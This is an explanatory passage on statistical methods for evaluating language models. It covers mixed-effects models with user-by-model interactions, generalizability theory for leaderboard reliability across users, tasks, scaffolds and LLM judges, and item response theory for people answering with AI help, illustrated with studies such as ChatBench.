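Many analyses include a random intercept for each person but no person-by-model interaction. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), for instance, fits such a formula to 29,140 combinations of participant, model and question. When the formula omits the interaction, its variance becomes part of the residual. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026), which also fits only main effects, therefore warns against calling the residual pure noise.

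In a balanced design, the estimated gaps between models stay the same whatever random effects the formula contains, but their standard errors can change, as *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015) points out. In the example, the gap between two models' averages has a standard error of √(2 × 1.87 / 200) = 0.137. The formula `rating ~ model + (1 | user)` pools the last two rows of the table into a residual of 1.50 and gives √(2 × 1.50 / 200) = 0.122. This is too small because the formula treats one user's five ratings of a model as independent evidence about how people in general like it, although all five contain the same UM.

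More tasks per user make the error worse. The last column shows how often a test at the 5% level would find a difference between two models that are equally good on average:

| Tasks per user and model | Correct standard error | Standard error without the interaction | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.137 | 0.122 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.090 | 0.061 | 18% |
| 50 | 0.077 | 0.039 | 32% |

*Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* reports the same pattern in simulations of a different design, with three experimental factors. With random intercepts alone, the false-positive rate rose from 6.9% to 19.7% as the number of repetitions increased from 4 to 16. Including the right random slope kept the rate between 5.0% and 6.3%.

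The argument against including every possible slope is that it can hide real effects. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes* summarises the dispute: missing slopes raise the rate of false positives, while superfluous slopes with tiny variances can reduce statistical power. But a `user:model` term adds only one parameter, so it is a reasonable precaution whenever users rate each model more than once.

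Kirk and colleagues also used only a participant intercept, but a second omission can offset the first. Each opening message went to all four models, so its difficulty cancels out of any comparison between them. The formula has no term for the message, so this shared difficulty stays in the residual and makes the standard errors too large. With the components of the running example, the two omissions would almost offset each other, and the formula would use a variance of 1.43 instead of the correct 1.48.

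### Right or wrong answers and votes

When the outcome is right or wrong, the mixed-effects model adds up the effects in log-odds:

log-odds of success = μ + U + T + M + UM + UT + TM

The formula in the software hardly changes, but E is gone, because chance now enters when the model turns the log-odds into a probability. To compare the interaction with chance, we can treat an answer as right whenever a hidden score, equal to the log-odds plus random noise, is above zero. This matches the log-odds model exactly if the noise follows the standard logistic distribution, which has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. The interaction's share of the total variance is V_UM divided by the sum of all the variance components plus 3.29.

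This 3.29 is the same in every analysis and sets the scale for everything else. Rescaling the running example so that V_E rises from 1.00 to 3.29 raises V_UM from 0.09 to 0.30. Because the noise can't grow to absorb an interaction the analyst leaves out, the other effects shrink towards zero instead. Variances from two log-odds models with different terms are therefore not directly comparable.

Estimation is also harder because the likelihood averages over all possible values of the random effects, and this average has no exact formula. lme4 can use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the curve to be averaged with a bell curve around its peak.

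For votes, a user-specific version of the Bradley-Terry model gives Model A the strength M_A + UM_A for a particular user, instead of M_A for everyone:

log-odds that the user prefers A to B = (M_A − M_B) + (UM_A − UM_B) + (TM_A − TM_B)

If every vote compares the same two models, the formula is `vote ~ 1 + (1 | user) + (1 | task)`, where a vote for Model A counts as 1. The user term is UM_A − UM_B, the user's personal preference for Model A, and its variance is 2V_UM. The user's leniency cancels out in the comparison. If 1 instead stood for the answer on the left, the user term would measure a habit of choosing the left side.

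*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) fits a mixed Bradley-Terry model to 12,249 votes by researchers comparing 23 models' answers to scientific questions. The formula has one random intercept for the model that wrote the first answer and another for the model that wrote the second. lme4 treats these as unrelated, so it estimates two strengths for each model. A ranking based on both correlates at 0.92 with the published leaderboard. The fullest version of the formula also lets a model's strength vary with the type and subject of the question, but it has no term for the voter, so it cannot show whether different researchers prefer different models.

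### Seven readers of short stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) does have a term for the voter. Seven annotators, all students of English or psychology at one university, read 60 pairs of short stories without knowing which model had written which. In each pair, one story came from a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before it answers, and the other from a model without this training. The annotators chose the better story overall and on five qualities such as empathy and engagement. With three match-ups of 20 pairs each, this gave 18 sets of 140 votes, and each set received its own log-odds model with random intercepts for pairs and annotators. The results for overall preference were:

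| Match-up | Votes for the reasoning model | 95% interval | Pair variance | Annotator variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 27.4% to 57.5% | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 (automatic reasoning) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 43.4% to 77.5% | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 45.7% to 80.8% | 0.00 | 0.58 |

The votes are coded by model, so the annotator variance is user-by-model interaction. A variance of 0.49 is a standard deviation of 0.70 in log-odds. If a typical annotator chooses GPT-5 60% of the time, annotators one standard deviation above or below choose it 75% or 43% of the time. Over all 18 sets, the median variance was 0.38 for annotators and 0.28 for pairs. The interaction in the running example happens to be of similar size. Its 2V_UM of 0.18 becomes 0.30 on the log-odds scale, because the noise variance of 2.00 in a gap between two ratings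 corresponds to 3.29 on that scale.

The interaction also makes the averages in these votes less certain. If the 140 votes in the second row were independent, the interval around 60.0% would run from about 52% to 68%, and GPT-5 would seem clearly better. The actual interval is twice as wide and includes 50%. When the analysts resampled only the pairs and ignored the grouping of votes by annotator, 10 of the 18 intervals excluded 50%, compared with 5 when the model included both groupings.

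Seven annotators are too few to estimate precisely how much people differ. Even if we knew each annotator's taste exactly, the variance in the wider population could plausibly be from 0.4 to almost 5 times the estimate. The study is good evidence that its annotators disagreed in consistent ways, with individuals choosing the reasoning model in between 37% and 80% of all pairs. But its variance estimates are rough and may not apply to other readers or other kinds of writing.

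### Forty-three clinicians and one model

Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, recruited 43 therapists and trainees. The participants paraphrased 35 statements by fictional clients, sent them to the language model OLMo-2-32b, and marked whether each response had certain features that clinicians recommend. A log-odds model for each feature had random intercepts for participants and statements. Based on 829 responses, the variances were:

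| Feature of the response | Participant variance | Statement variance |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the risk | 1.99 | 0.05 |
| Names a specific source of help | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Invites the person to continue | 2.01 | 0.65 |

For the first feature, participants account for 1.99 / (1.99 + 0.05 + 3.29) = 37% of the variance left after the fixed effects, and statements for 1%. With only one model, V_U and V_UM can't be separated, so the large participant share isn't evidence of user-by-model interaction.

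The 1.99 is hard to interpret even as a measure of strictness. Each participant judged only the responses to their own paraphrases, so the variance also includes differences in wording and chance variation in the model's replies. Judd and colleagues add that an interaction between participants and statements, which their formula omits, may have inflated the estimate, and they leave the variances out of their main findings. Having several clinicians judge the same responses from two or more models would separate these sources.

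### Estimates of zero

The interaction mean square can be smaller than the residual mean square by chance. Subtracting the residual then gives a negative estimate, even though variances cannot be negative. REML keeps the estimate at zero instead, and lme4 reports the fit as singular. Replacing a negative estimate with zero can be harmless. For example, *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) decomposes the variance in 432,000 scores for rewritten complaints and sets one estimate to zero that was only about −0.00000001.

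In a small study, an estimate of zero is much weaker evidence that the true variance is zero. If 10 users rated 6 models on 2 tasks each, the estimate of V_UM would be zero about a third of the time even though the true value is 0.09. The estimated pair variance was zero in 6 of the 18 analyses of short stories, but each analysis had only 20 pairs and 7 votes per pair, so the pairs may well have differed. Analysts usually report an interval along with the estimate, or use a Bayesian prior that makes exactly zero implausible. Removing the interaction is riskier, because the standard errors then depend on the true variance being zero. An analyst who has to simplify the model can drop the covariances between slopes first.

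### Few models

A study with many users may still have only a few models. In the worked example, the estimate of V_M has 5 degrees of freedom, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.59. The estimate of V_UM is less affected because it uses every combination of user and model, which gives it 195 degrees of freedom in the example. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), a hundred people play alongside artificial agents, and the paper warns that even ten agents per training method are too few to estimate precisely how much agents differ. When there are so few models, analysts usually treat them as fixed and report the gaps between them.

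### Effects that don't follow a bell curve

Mixed-effects software generally assumes that random effects are normally distributed, but users' preferences may not be. If 2% of users had a preference of 3 points between two models, half of them in each direction, and everyone else had none, the variance of the preferences would be 0.02 × 9 = 0.18. The running example has the same variance, but almost everyone in it has a mild preference. The standard reply is that the variance estimate remains valid in a balanced design, since subtracting mean squares doesn't require normality. Statements about individuals are less reliable, since only 1% of users in this population would prefer the weaker model, compared with the earlier figure of 24%. A plot of each user's average gap between the models can reveal such a minority if each user has rated enough tasks.

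### Models as random draws

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* trained ten agents under each method. It is reasonable to treat these agents as random draws, because another training run would have produced a slightly different agent. This is less reasonable for commercial language models, because a few companies make most of them and models from the same company resemble each other. New models also tend to be better than old ones, so they are not draws from the same population.

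Here too, analysts can treat models as fixed. The user-by-model interaction stays random because new users have different tastes even when the models stay the same. In the balanced example, treating models as fixed leaves the estimate of V_UM at 0.09, but the estimate then measures users' disagreement about these six models and may not hold for a seventh.

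## Generalizability theory and the choice of what is being ranked

Generalizability theory, the subject of the 1972 book by Cronbach and colleagues, uses the variance components of single ratings to work out how reliable the averages on a leaderboard are.

An analyst first chooses the object of measurement, which is whatever will be ranked or scored. This is usually the pupil in schools and the model on a leaderboard. Psychometricians use the term facets for the other sources of variation, such as users and tasks. A model's universe score, μ + M in the notation used here, is the average score it would receive from all users on all tasks in the population of interest.

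The same kind of data can be used to rank other things. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), language models are the raters and the object of measurement is the material they score. Differences between models therefore count as a source of error, whereas a leaderboard is meant to show them.

### From a first study to other designs

The theory uses two kinds of study. A generalizability study, or G study, estimates the variance components from data on a range of users and tasks. A decision study, or D study, uses those components to predict how reliable other designs would be, often without new data.

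Brennan's *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment* gives an example in which raters score people's performance on tasks. The variance between people is 0.298 and the person-by-task interaction is 0.493, so a person's standing depends heavily on the task. The person-by-rater interaction is zero to three decimal places. In the D study, five tasks with three raters each give a reliability of 0.73 for ranking people, and ten tasks with one rater each give 0.82. The second design is more reliable even though it needs only 10 scores per person instead of 15, because the extra tasks reduce the largest source of error.

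Messing makes similar projections for language models that judge whether 141 answers from other models are safe. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error of the average by 49% but require nine times as many judgments. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would require 120 times as many judgments as the one-prompt, one-judge design and reduce the error by only another 5%.

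### Errors in rank and errors in level

Suppose n_u users give the same n_t tasks to every model and rate all the answers. Each model's average contains its universe score plus the averages of U, T, UM, UT, TM and E over those users and tasks. The averages of U, T and UT cancel when we compare models, which leaves UM, TM and E to affect the ranking. Averaging divides the variance of each by the number of independent values in the average:

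relative error = V_UM/n_u + V_TM/n_t + V_E/(n_u n_t)

The generalizability coefficient, written Eρ², is the share of the variance between the models' averages that comes from their universe scores:

generalizability coefficient = V_M / (V_M + V_UM/n_u + V_TM/n_t + V_E/(n_u n_t))

With 50 users and 10 tasks, the running example has a relative error of 0.0018 + 0.0120 + 0.0020 = 0.0158 and a coefficient of 0.09 / 0.1058 = 0.85. A second leaderboard with 50 new users and 10 new tasks should therefore correlate at about 0.85 with the first.

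Someone who wants to know whether a model really averages above 5 has more to worry about. A harsh panel or a hard set of tasks can push a good model below the threshold. The absolute error therefore includes the variation that cancels in a ranking:

absolute error = relative error + V_U/n_u + V_T/n_t + V_UT/(n_u n_t)

The dependability coefficient, Φ, uses the absolute error in place of the relative error. In the running example, the absolute error is 0.0391 and Φ is 0.70. Because users in the example differ greatly in leniency, the gap between Φ and the generalizability coefficient is wider than in Brennan's D study, where Φ is 0.70 for the first design and 0.80 for the second.

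The next table divides 500 ratings per model between users and tasks in different ways:

| Users | Shared tasks | Generalizability (ranking) | Dependability (level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 500 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

Recruiting more users for the same 10 tasks would raise the coefficient only from 0.85 to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.012) = 0.88, even with unlimited users, because they would all see the same accidental strengths and weaknesses of the models on those tasks. If each of the 50 users instead brought 10 tasks of their own and gave them to every model, the leaderboard would cover 500 tasks and the coefficient would be 0.96.

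### How precise the coefficient is

With a coefficient of 0.85, many pairs of models still cannot be reliably told apart. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) recommends reporting the minimum detectable difference, which is 1.96 × √(2 × relative error). With 50 users and 10 tasks, this is 0.35 points, and about 59% of the pairs of models in the running example have a true difference smaller than that.

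Another advantage of the minimum detectable difference is that, unlike the coefficient, it does not depend on V_M. In the six-model example in the last section, the interval for V_M was 0.03 to 0.59, so the coefficient for 50 users and 10 tasks could be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.97.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) shows how severe this problem can be. Its main generalizability analysis has five models, and the model-by-benchmark interaction makes up about 59% of the random variance. Three alternative analyses give coefficients of 0.58, 0.00 and 0.37. Their intervals all run from zero to at least 0.75, so these data can't show whether the ranking is fairly reliable or worthless.

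### From the population to one user

The formula also applies to a panel of one. With one user and unlimited tasks, the task and noise terms disappear but V_UM remains in full:

V_M / (V_M + V_UM) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.50

This coefficient describes how well one person's settled opinion of the models reflects the population's. A leaderboard reader has the opposite problem of using the population's average to predict one person's opinion, but the correlation is the same in both directions. The population's score for a model varies with M and the user's own long-run score with M + UM. Their covariance is V_M, so the correlation is

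V_M / √(V_M × (V_M + V_UM)) = √0.50 = 0.71

A leaderboard's scores can correlate at most 0.71 with a randomly chosen user's own scores, and an actual leaderboard's correlation is slightly lower. For the leaderboard with 50 users and 10 tasks, it is √0.85 × 0.71 = 0.65. Expanding that leaderboard to 1,000 users and 200 tasks would raise its generalizability coefficient from 0.85 to 0.99 but the correlation only from 0.65 to 0.70.

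A leaderboard can therefore be very reliable and still be a weak guide to one person, whose own taste is error in a ranking for the population but part of what a personal ranking should measure. The universe score for a personal ranking is μ + U + M + UM, and a different coefficient applies. If the user tests every model on n_t tasks of their own, the reliability of the resulting ranking is

(V_M + V_UM) / (V_M + V_UM + (V_TM + V_E)/n_t)

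With 10 tasks this is 0.18 / 0.292 = 0.62, well below the leaderboard's 0.85. But the user's test correlates at √0.62 = 0.79 with their own long-run scores, compared with 0.65 for the leaderboard. Seven tasks per model would be enough to do slightly better than a perfect leaderboard. These figures depend on the running example's assumption that V_UM is as large as V_M. If V_UM were 0.01, the population's scores would correlate at 0.95 with the user's own, and few people would need to run a test.

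### Models and scaffolds

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) show how much the object of measurement can matter in practice. They study agents, which are language models that use tools to complete tasks in several steps. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that keeps track of the work, offers the model tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy and colleagues call a model combined with a scaffold a system.

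The study uses 22 agent benchmarks. Nine come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which is run by a research group at Princeton. These nine provide 29,923 attempts at 1,117 tasks by 54 models with 13 scaffolds, where the same language model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two models. The other 13 benchmarks come from the Harbor Index, a collection of difficult tasks from many benchmarks.

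Each attempt is a success or a failure. For each of the nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues fit a Bayesian log-odds model with random effects for tasks (T), models (M), scaffolds (S) and their pairs:

log-odds of success = μ + T + M + S + TM + TS + MS

Few combinations of task, model and scaffold have repeated attempts, so the three-way interaction merges with chance into a residual of 3.29, the fixed noise variance of a log-odds model. The coefficient for ranking models has the same form as before, with scaffolds in place of users:

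V_M / (V_M + V_MS/n_s + V_TM/n_t + 3.29/(n_s n_t))

For ranking systems, a good scaffold or a good match between model and scaffold is part of what the benchmark should measure. V_S and V_MS therefore join V_M as signal, and only variation between tasks and chance count as error:

(V_M + V_S + V_MS) / (V_M + V_S + V_MS + (V_TM + V_TS + 3.29)/n_t)

Hardy and colleagues report these medians from the Bayesian fit:

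| Benchmark | Kind of task | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published results | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Data analysis | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | Customer service | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Repairing software | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
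| USACO | Competitive programming | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | General assistance | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | Time-consuming web searches | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Using live websites | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

All nine benchmarks rank fixed systems reliably, with coefficients from 0.935 to 0.994, but the coefficients for the underlying models range from 0.148 to 0.841. A company can trust the order of systems on Online-Mind2Web if it wants to deploy one of them, at least for similar tasks, but it learns very little from the same results if it plans to put one of the models into its own scaffold.

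The last column gives the upper limit on the coefficient as tasks are added, V_M / (V_M + V_MS/n_s), because more tasks shrink the V_TM and residual terms but not V_MS/n_s. The largest possible gain is 0.097, on τ-bench Airline. Online-Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, and an infinite number would raise its coefficient by only 0.005.

These ceilings appear to describe rankings from a single scaffold, although each benchmark has two or three. On τ-bench Airline, Hardy and colleagues attribute an average of 3.5% of the variance to models and 2.0% to the model-by-scaffold interaction. With unlimited tasks, reliability would then be 3.5 / 5.5 = 0.64 with one scaffold and 0.84 with three. The published ceiling of 0.669 is much closer to 0.64, which corresponds to the formula for one user. If this reading is right, an average over several scaffolds would be more reliable than the table indicates.

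Hardy and colleagues also estimate how closely the ranking of models under one scaffold matches their ranking under another on the same tasks. This inter-scaffold reliability ranges from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The estimates are rough, and the 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, and most benchmarks pair a general scaffold with one or two specialised ones. The model-by-scaffold interaction may therefore partly reflect the difference between general and specialised scaffolds.

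Absolute scores are less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks. On several, the dependability coefficient stays near zero however many tasks the benchmark has, because changing the scaffold can raise or lower every model's score.

Adding tasks from different benchmarks raises reliability more than adding the same number of tasks from one benchmark. In a joint analysis of the nine benchmarks, the projected reliability of a general ranking of models rises from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with all nine. About 14 tasks per benchmark would be enough for a reliability of 0.71 and would cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. The Harbor Index data, used only in this part of the study, show the same pattern.

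The model effects from the joint analysis also agree better with four outside benchmarks than simple average scores do, with a mean Kendall rank correlation of 0.79 versus 0.46. But three of the four comparisons involve only six or seven models, and the intervals for the differences all include zero.

Hardy and colleagues vary scaffolds, not users. Users enter the formula for ranking models in the same way as scaffolds, so the same algebra applies. The paper's numerical results can't be used for users, though, because a scaffold that gives a model the wrong tools can make it fail outright, and the data don't show how much people differ in which model suits them.

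The coefficient for systems counts V_S as signal because a company can choose a better scaffold. It has no exact counterpart for users, because a user who chooses a model can't also choose to be more lenient. Counting V_U as signal in the user's own test of 10 tasks would raise the coefficient from 0.62 to 0.82, but the test would be no better at distinguishing the models.

### Language models as judges

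Anand's study is closer to the case of users, because its interaction is between systems and the judges that score them, although the judges are language models. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) on a scale from 0 to 5, three times per answer. With one judge and unlimited questions, the coefficient has the same form as the one-user formula, with the system-by-judge interaction in place of V_UM.

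On questions from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, this coefficient is 0.600, so the scores of a single judge would correlate at √0.600 = 0.77 with the average of the population of judges. But the nine judges include an outdated model, a deliberately weak one and a second copy of another judge. With only the six current models, the coefficient rises to 0.798 and the correlation to 0.89. The same restriction raises the coefficient from 0.792 to 0.918 on questions from Arena-Hard, another benchmark. Anand concludes that a reliability figure is meaningless unless the report also names the population of judges.

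The method of judging made an even larger difference. When four judges chose between each system's answer and a fixed baseline model's answer, instead of giving scores, the one-judge coefficient was 0.986. Some of the disagreement in scores may therefore have come from judges who ranked the systems alike but used the scale differently. With only 11 systems, the interval for the coefficient runs from 0.934 to 1.000.

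Human voters may not agree as closely as these judges, as the paired comparisons by the seven readers of short stories suggest.

### Users and tasks as draws from a population

Projecting results to new users assumes that the users in the study are exchangeable with those in the target population. This means that, before seeing any ratings, the analyst should have no reason to expect one user to favour different models from another. Projecting to new tasks requires the same assumption about tasks.

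Researchers usually assume that the tasks and raters in a study represent larger universes, rather than checking. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats both as random on this assumption. With two tasks of each type and two human raters, the study can estimate how much those raters differ, but it cannot show whether they represent raters elsewhere.

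Suppose, extending the running example, that users belong to many professions, and that the V_UM of 0.09 consists of 0.04 for differences in taste between professions and 0.05 for differences within them. If all 50 users on a panel are programmers, the tastes they share look like differences in the general quality of the models, so the analyst estimates V_M as 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 and V_UM as 0.05. With 10 tasks, the coefficient seems to be 0.13 / 0.145 = 0.90, but for ranking models for people of all professions, its true value is 0.09 / 0.145 = 0.62. Adding more programmers would make the results more consistent but would not remove their shared taste from the average.

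To detect this problem, the analyst needs users from several professions, not just programmers, and a term for the profession-by-model interaction. A simpler check is to split the panel in two, first at random and then by profession. If the two halves agree less about the models when split by profession than when split at random, users from different professions are not exchangeable.

Judges and tasks have both failed checks of this kind. In a further experiment, Anand used five openly available models as judges. After correcting for differences in how judges used the scale, disagreement between judges from different model families was 2.17 times as large as disagreement between judges from the same family. Five judges from one family therefore provide less evidence than five independent judges would. In their joint analysis, Hardy and colleagues find that some models do consistently better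 on one benchmark than on another. Tasks from a single benchmark are therefore not exchangeable with agent tasks in general, which is why spreading tasks over nine benchmarks raises the projected reliability.

The correlation of 0.71 also depends on the assumption, because it applies only to a user drawn at random from the same population as the panel. If the panel is all programmers, a very large leaderboard would correlate at √(0.13 / 0.18) = 0.85 with the long-run scores of another programmer. For a user from a different profession, the correlation would be 0.09 / √(0.13 × 0.18) = 0.59.

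## Item response theory when a person and a model answer together

Item response theory (IRT) gives the probability that a particular test-taker gets a particular item right, whereas generalizability theory deals with averages. Psychometricians developed IRT for exams, where each pupil answers alone, and AI researchers often treat a language model as the test-taker. When a person consults a model before answering, the result depends on both, so the equation needs a term for each.

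### From the Rasch model to several facets

The simplest IRT model is the Rasch model:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty

An item's difficulty is the level of ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly, as *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) explains. The chance rises to 73% when the test-taker's ability is one unit above the difficulty, and to 88% when it is two units above.

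The Rasch model is a logistic mixed model with main effects for person and item and no interactions. An item's difficulty is the task effect T with its sign reversed, and the formula in lme4 would be `correct ~ 1 + (1 | person) + (1 | item)`. Analysts often treat the items as fixed and the people as random draws from a normal distribution.

The many-facet Rasch model adds a term for each further source of variation, such as the strictness of an examiner. For a user who answers with the help of a model, it becomes:

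log-odds of success = user ability + model strength − task difficulty

The invented rating in the first section had effects of 0.6 for the user, 0.3 for the model, −0.4 for the task and −0.3 for the user-by-model interaction. Suppose these numbers describe success instead of ratings, and that an average user with an average model has a 50% chance on an average task. Multiplying the effects by √3.29 = 1.81 puts them on the log-odds scale. The user's ability is then 1.1, the model's strength 0.5 and the task's difficulty 0.7. Without the interaction, the log-odds are 1.1 + 0.5 − 0.7 = 0.9. The odds are e^0.9 = 2.46, and the probability of success is 2.46 / 3.46 = 71%.

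The interaction lowers the log-odds by another 0.5, to 0.4, which gives a probability of 60%. Without a user-by-model term, the many-facet model would predict 71% and would keep overestimating this user's success with this model, no matter how many tasks the analyst added.

### Discrimination and multiple abilities

Some items separate strong from weak test-takers better than others do. The two-parameter model gives each item a discrimination as well as a difficulty:

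log-odds of a correct answer = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

Suppose two test-takers with abilities of 1 and −1 attempt an item of difficulty 0. Their chances of success are 62% and 38% if the item's discrimination is 0.5, and 88% and 12% if it is 2.

Discrimination is a restricted form of interaction between test-taker and item. If we write it as 1 + d, the log-odds are the sum of the ability, a constant for the item, and the product d × ability, which is the interaction. A full interaction for 100 models and 1,000 items would have 100,000 separate effects, while the two-parameter model adds only one number per item.

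Under this restriction, as long as every discrimination is positive, the more able of two models has the better chance on every item, so the equation can't describe a pair in which one model is better at code and the other at verse. Likewise, if users take the place of items, a user with high discrimination would see larger differences between models than other users do but would rank the models in the same order.

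Two language models that answer the same number of items correctly on the same test receive the same ability in the Rasch model, but they may receive different abilities in the two-parameter model. *Position* (2025) points out that this is because their errors may fall on items with different discriminations. An IRT ranking can therefore differ from a ranking by accuracy even when both use the same answers.

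Analysts can allow for reversals by giving each test-taker several abilities and letting the weight on each ability vary by item. In an invented example, Model A has an ability of 1 in code and 0 in verse, and Model B has the opposite. On a code item of difficulty 0, Model A has a 73% chance of answering correctly and Model B has a 50% chance. On a verse item of the same difficulty, the chances are reversed.

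Gor, Daumé and colleagues, in *Do great minds think alike?*, used an IRT framework to compare 155 people and about 70 AI systems on thousands of quiz questions. They found that the contestants' strengths varied by area of knowledge and kind of reasoning. But the people and the systems answered separately, so the data do not show how well any of them would do together.

### Differential item functioning

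An item shows differential item functioning, or DIF, when people of the same ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. DIF is an interaction between group and item, so if one group does better on all items by the same amount in log-odds, the groups differ in ability and there is no DIF.

Suppose programmers differ from lawyers by +0.5, +0.5 and −0.3 in log-odds on three invented tasks. Programmers may be more able in general by 0.5, with the third task unusually hard for them by 0.8. Or they may be less able by 0.3, with the first two tasks unusually easy for them by 0.8. Both explanations fit the data equally well. To choose between them, an analyst has to assume that certain tasks, called anchor items, are equally hard for both groups.

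When models take the place of items, differential item functioning (DIF) becomes a group-by-model interaction, in which programmers and lawyers who are equally lenient overall rate the same model differently. The anchor problem remains, since without an anchor analysts cannot tell whether programmers like one model unusually well or dislike all the others. The gaps between models within each group are the same either way.

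### ChatBench

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) provides the main data on people and models answering the same questions alone and together. It covers 396 multiple-choice MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, and two models released in 2024, the strong GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered every question 50 times by itself.

For the main study, the team recruited 650 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The team randomly assigned each person one subject, a batch of 12 questions and one of the two models. Each person answered three questions alone and nine after chatting with the model, and earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer. Half the participants had to try each of the nine questions alone before using the model ("answer first"), and the other half could use the model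 immediately ("direct"). Participants couldn't copy and paste the questions, so they had to rephrase them or type them out. Including two pilot studies, the dataset contains 7,336 conversations.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the main study. For the model alone, it uses results from the test that let the model answer freely, which is closer to ordinary use than a test that allows only a single letter.

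| Subject and model | User alone | Model alone | Together, direct | Together, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths, GPT-4o | 78 | 99 | 92 | 90 |
| Elementary maths, Llama | 81 | 88 | 86 | 90 |
| High school maths, GPT-4o | 41 | 85 | 70 | 73 |
| High school maths, Llama | 45 | 64 | 62 | 64 |
| College maths, GPT-4o | 28 | 73 | 52 | 52 |
| College maths, Llama | 40 | 41 | 46 | 48 |
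| Physics, GPT-4o | 55 | 97 | 84 | 84 |
| Physics, Llama | 46 | 62 | 67 | 73 |
| Moral reasoning, GPT-4o | 73 | 72 | 79 | 78 |
| Moral reasoning, Llama | 79 | 49 | 72 | 74 |

GPT-4o users scored higher with the model than without it in every subject, although the gain in moral reasoning could be due to chance. In maths and physics, they still scored lower than GPT-4o alone. Llama users scored slightly lower in moral reasoning with the model than without it, but this difference could also be due to chance.

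### The gap between the two models

On average, GPT-4o alone was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama alone. When people used the models, the gap was 9 points in the direct condition and 5 points in the answer-first condition. Based on the subject averages in the table, the gap in log-odds also falls from about 1.3 to 0.4 and 0.3, respectively. The percentage scale alone therefore doesn't explain the change.

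Chance probably made the gap between the models look somewhat too small when people used them, because the people who received Llama scored about 3 points higher on their own, averaged over the five subjects. If this advantage carried over in full to their work with the model, the gap for equally able users would be roughly 9 to 12 points, still less than half the gap between the models alone.

The conversations suggest why the gap shrinks. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always got right by itself but that users got wrong with its help. The model gave the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. In most of them, the user did not ask the benchmark question in close to its original words, and users often left out information the model needed. Llama made more mistakes, but users caught some of them.

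A question's difficulty for a model alone is also a poor guide to its difficulty for a user with that model. Across questions, the model's accuracy alone and users' accuracy with the model correlate at about 0.45. Sampling noise doesn't explain this. If users with the model had the same chance of success on each question as the model alone, noise would still leave a correlation of 0.88 to 0.94. An analyst who takes item difficulties from an ordinary benchmark and only adds a term for the user would therefore predict many answers badly.

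The smaller gap is not itself a user-by-model interaction, because it could be the same for every user.

### A separate ability for working with a model

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, apply a Bayesian IRT model to data from 667 people who worked with the same two models. It gives each person one ability for answering alone and another for answering with AI. In simplified form, the two equations are:

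log-odds of success alone = solo ability − task difficulty

log-odds of success with AI = collaborative ability + model strength − task difficulty

If people differed only in how much they know, the two abilities would rise and fall together and one number per person would be enough. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) reports a comparison between versions with one and two abilities. The version with two scores 50.9 higher, with a standard error of 10.2, on expected log predictive density, which measures how well a statistical model predicts unseen answers. The difference is about five times its standard error, which is strong evidence that the abilities are distinct.

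The comparison is weaker evidence that separating the abilities matters much for any one answer. ChatBench's design implies around 11,000 answers from 667 people. If the comparison covers all of them, estimating separate abilities raises the probability assigned to a typical answer by only about half a percent.

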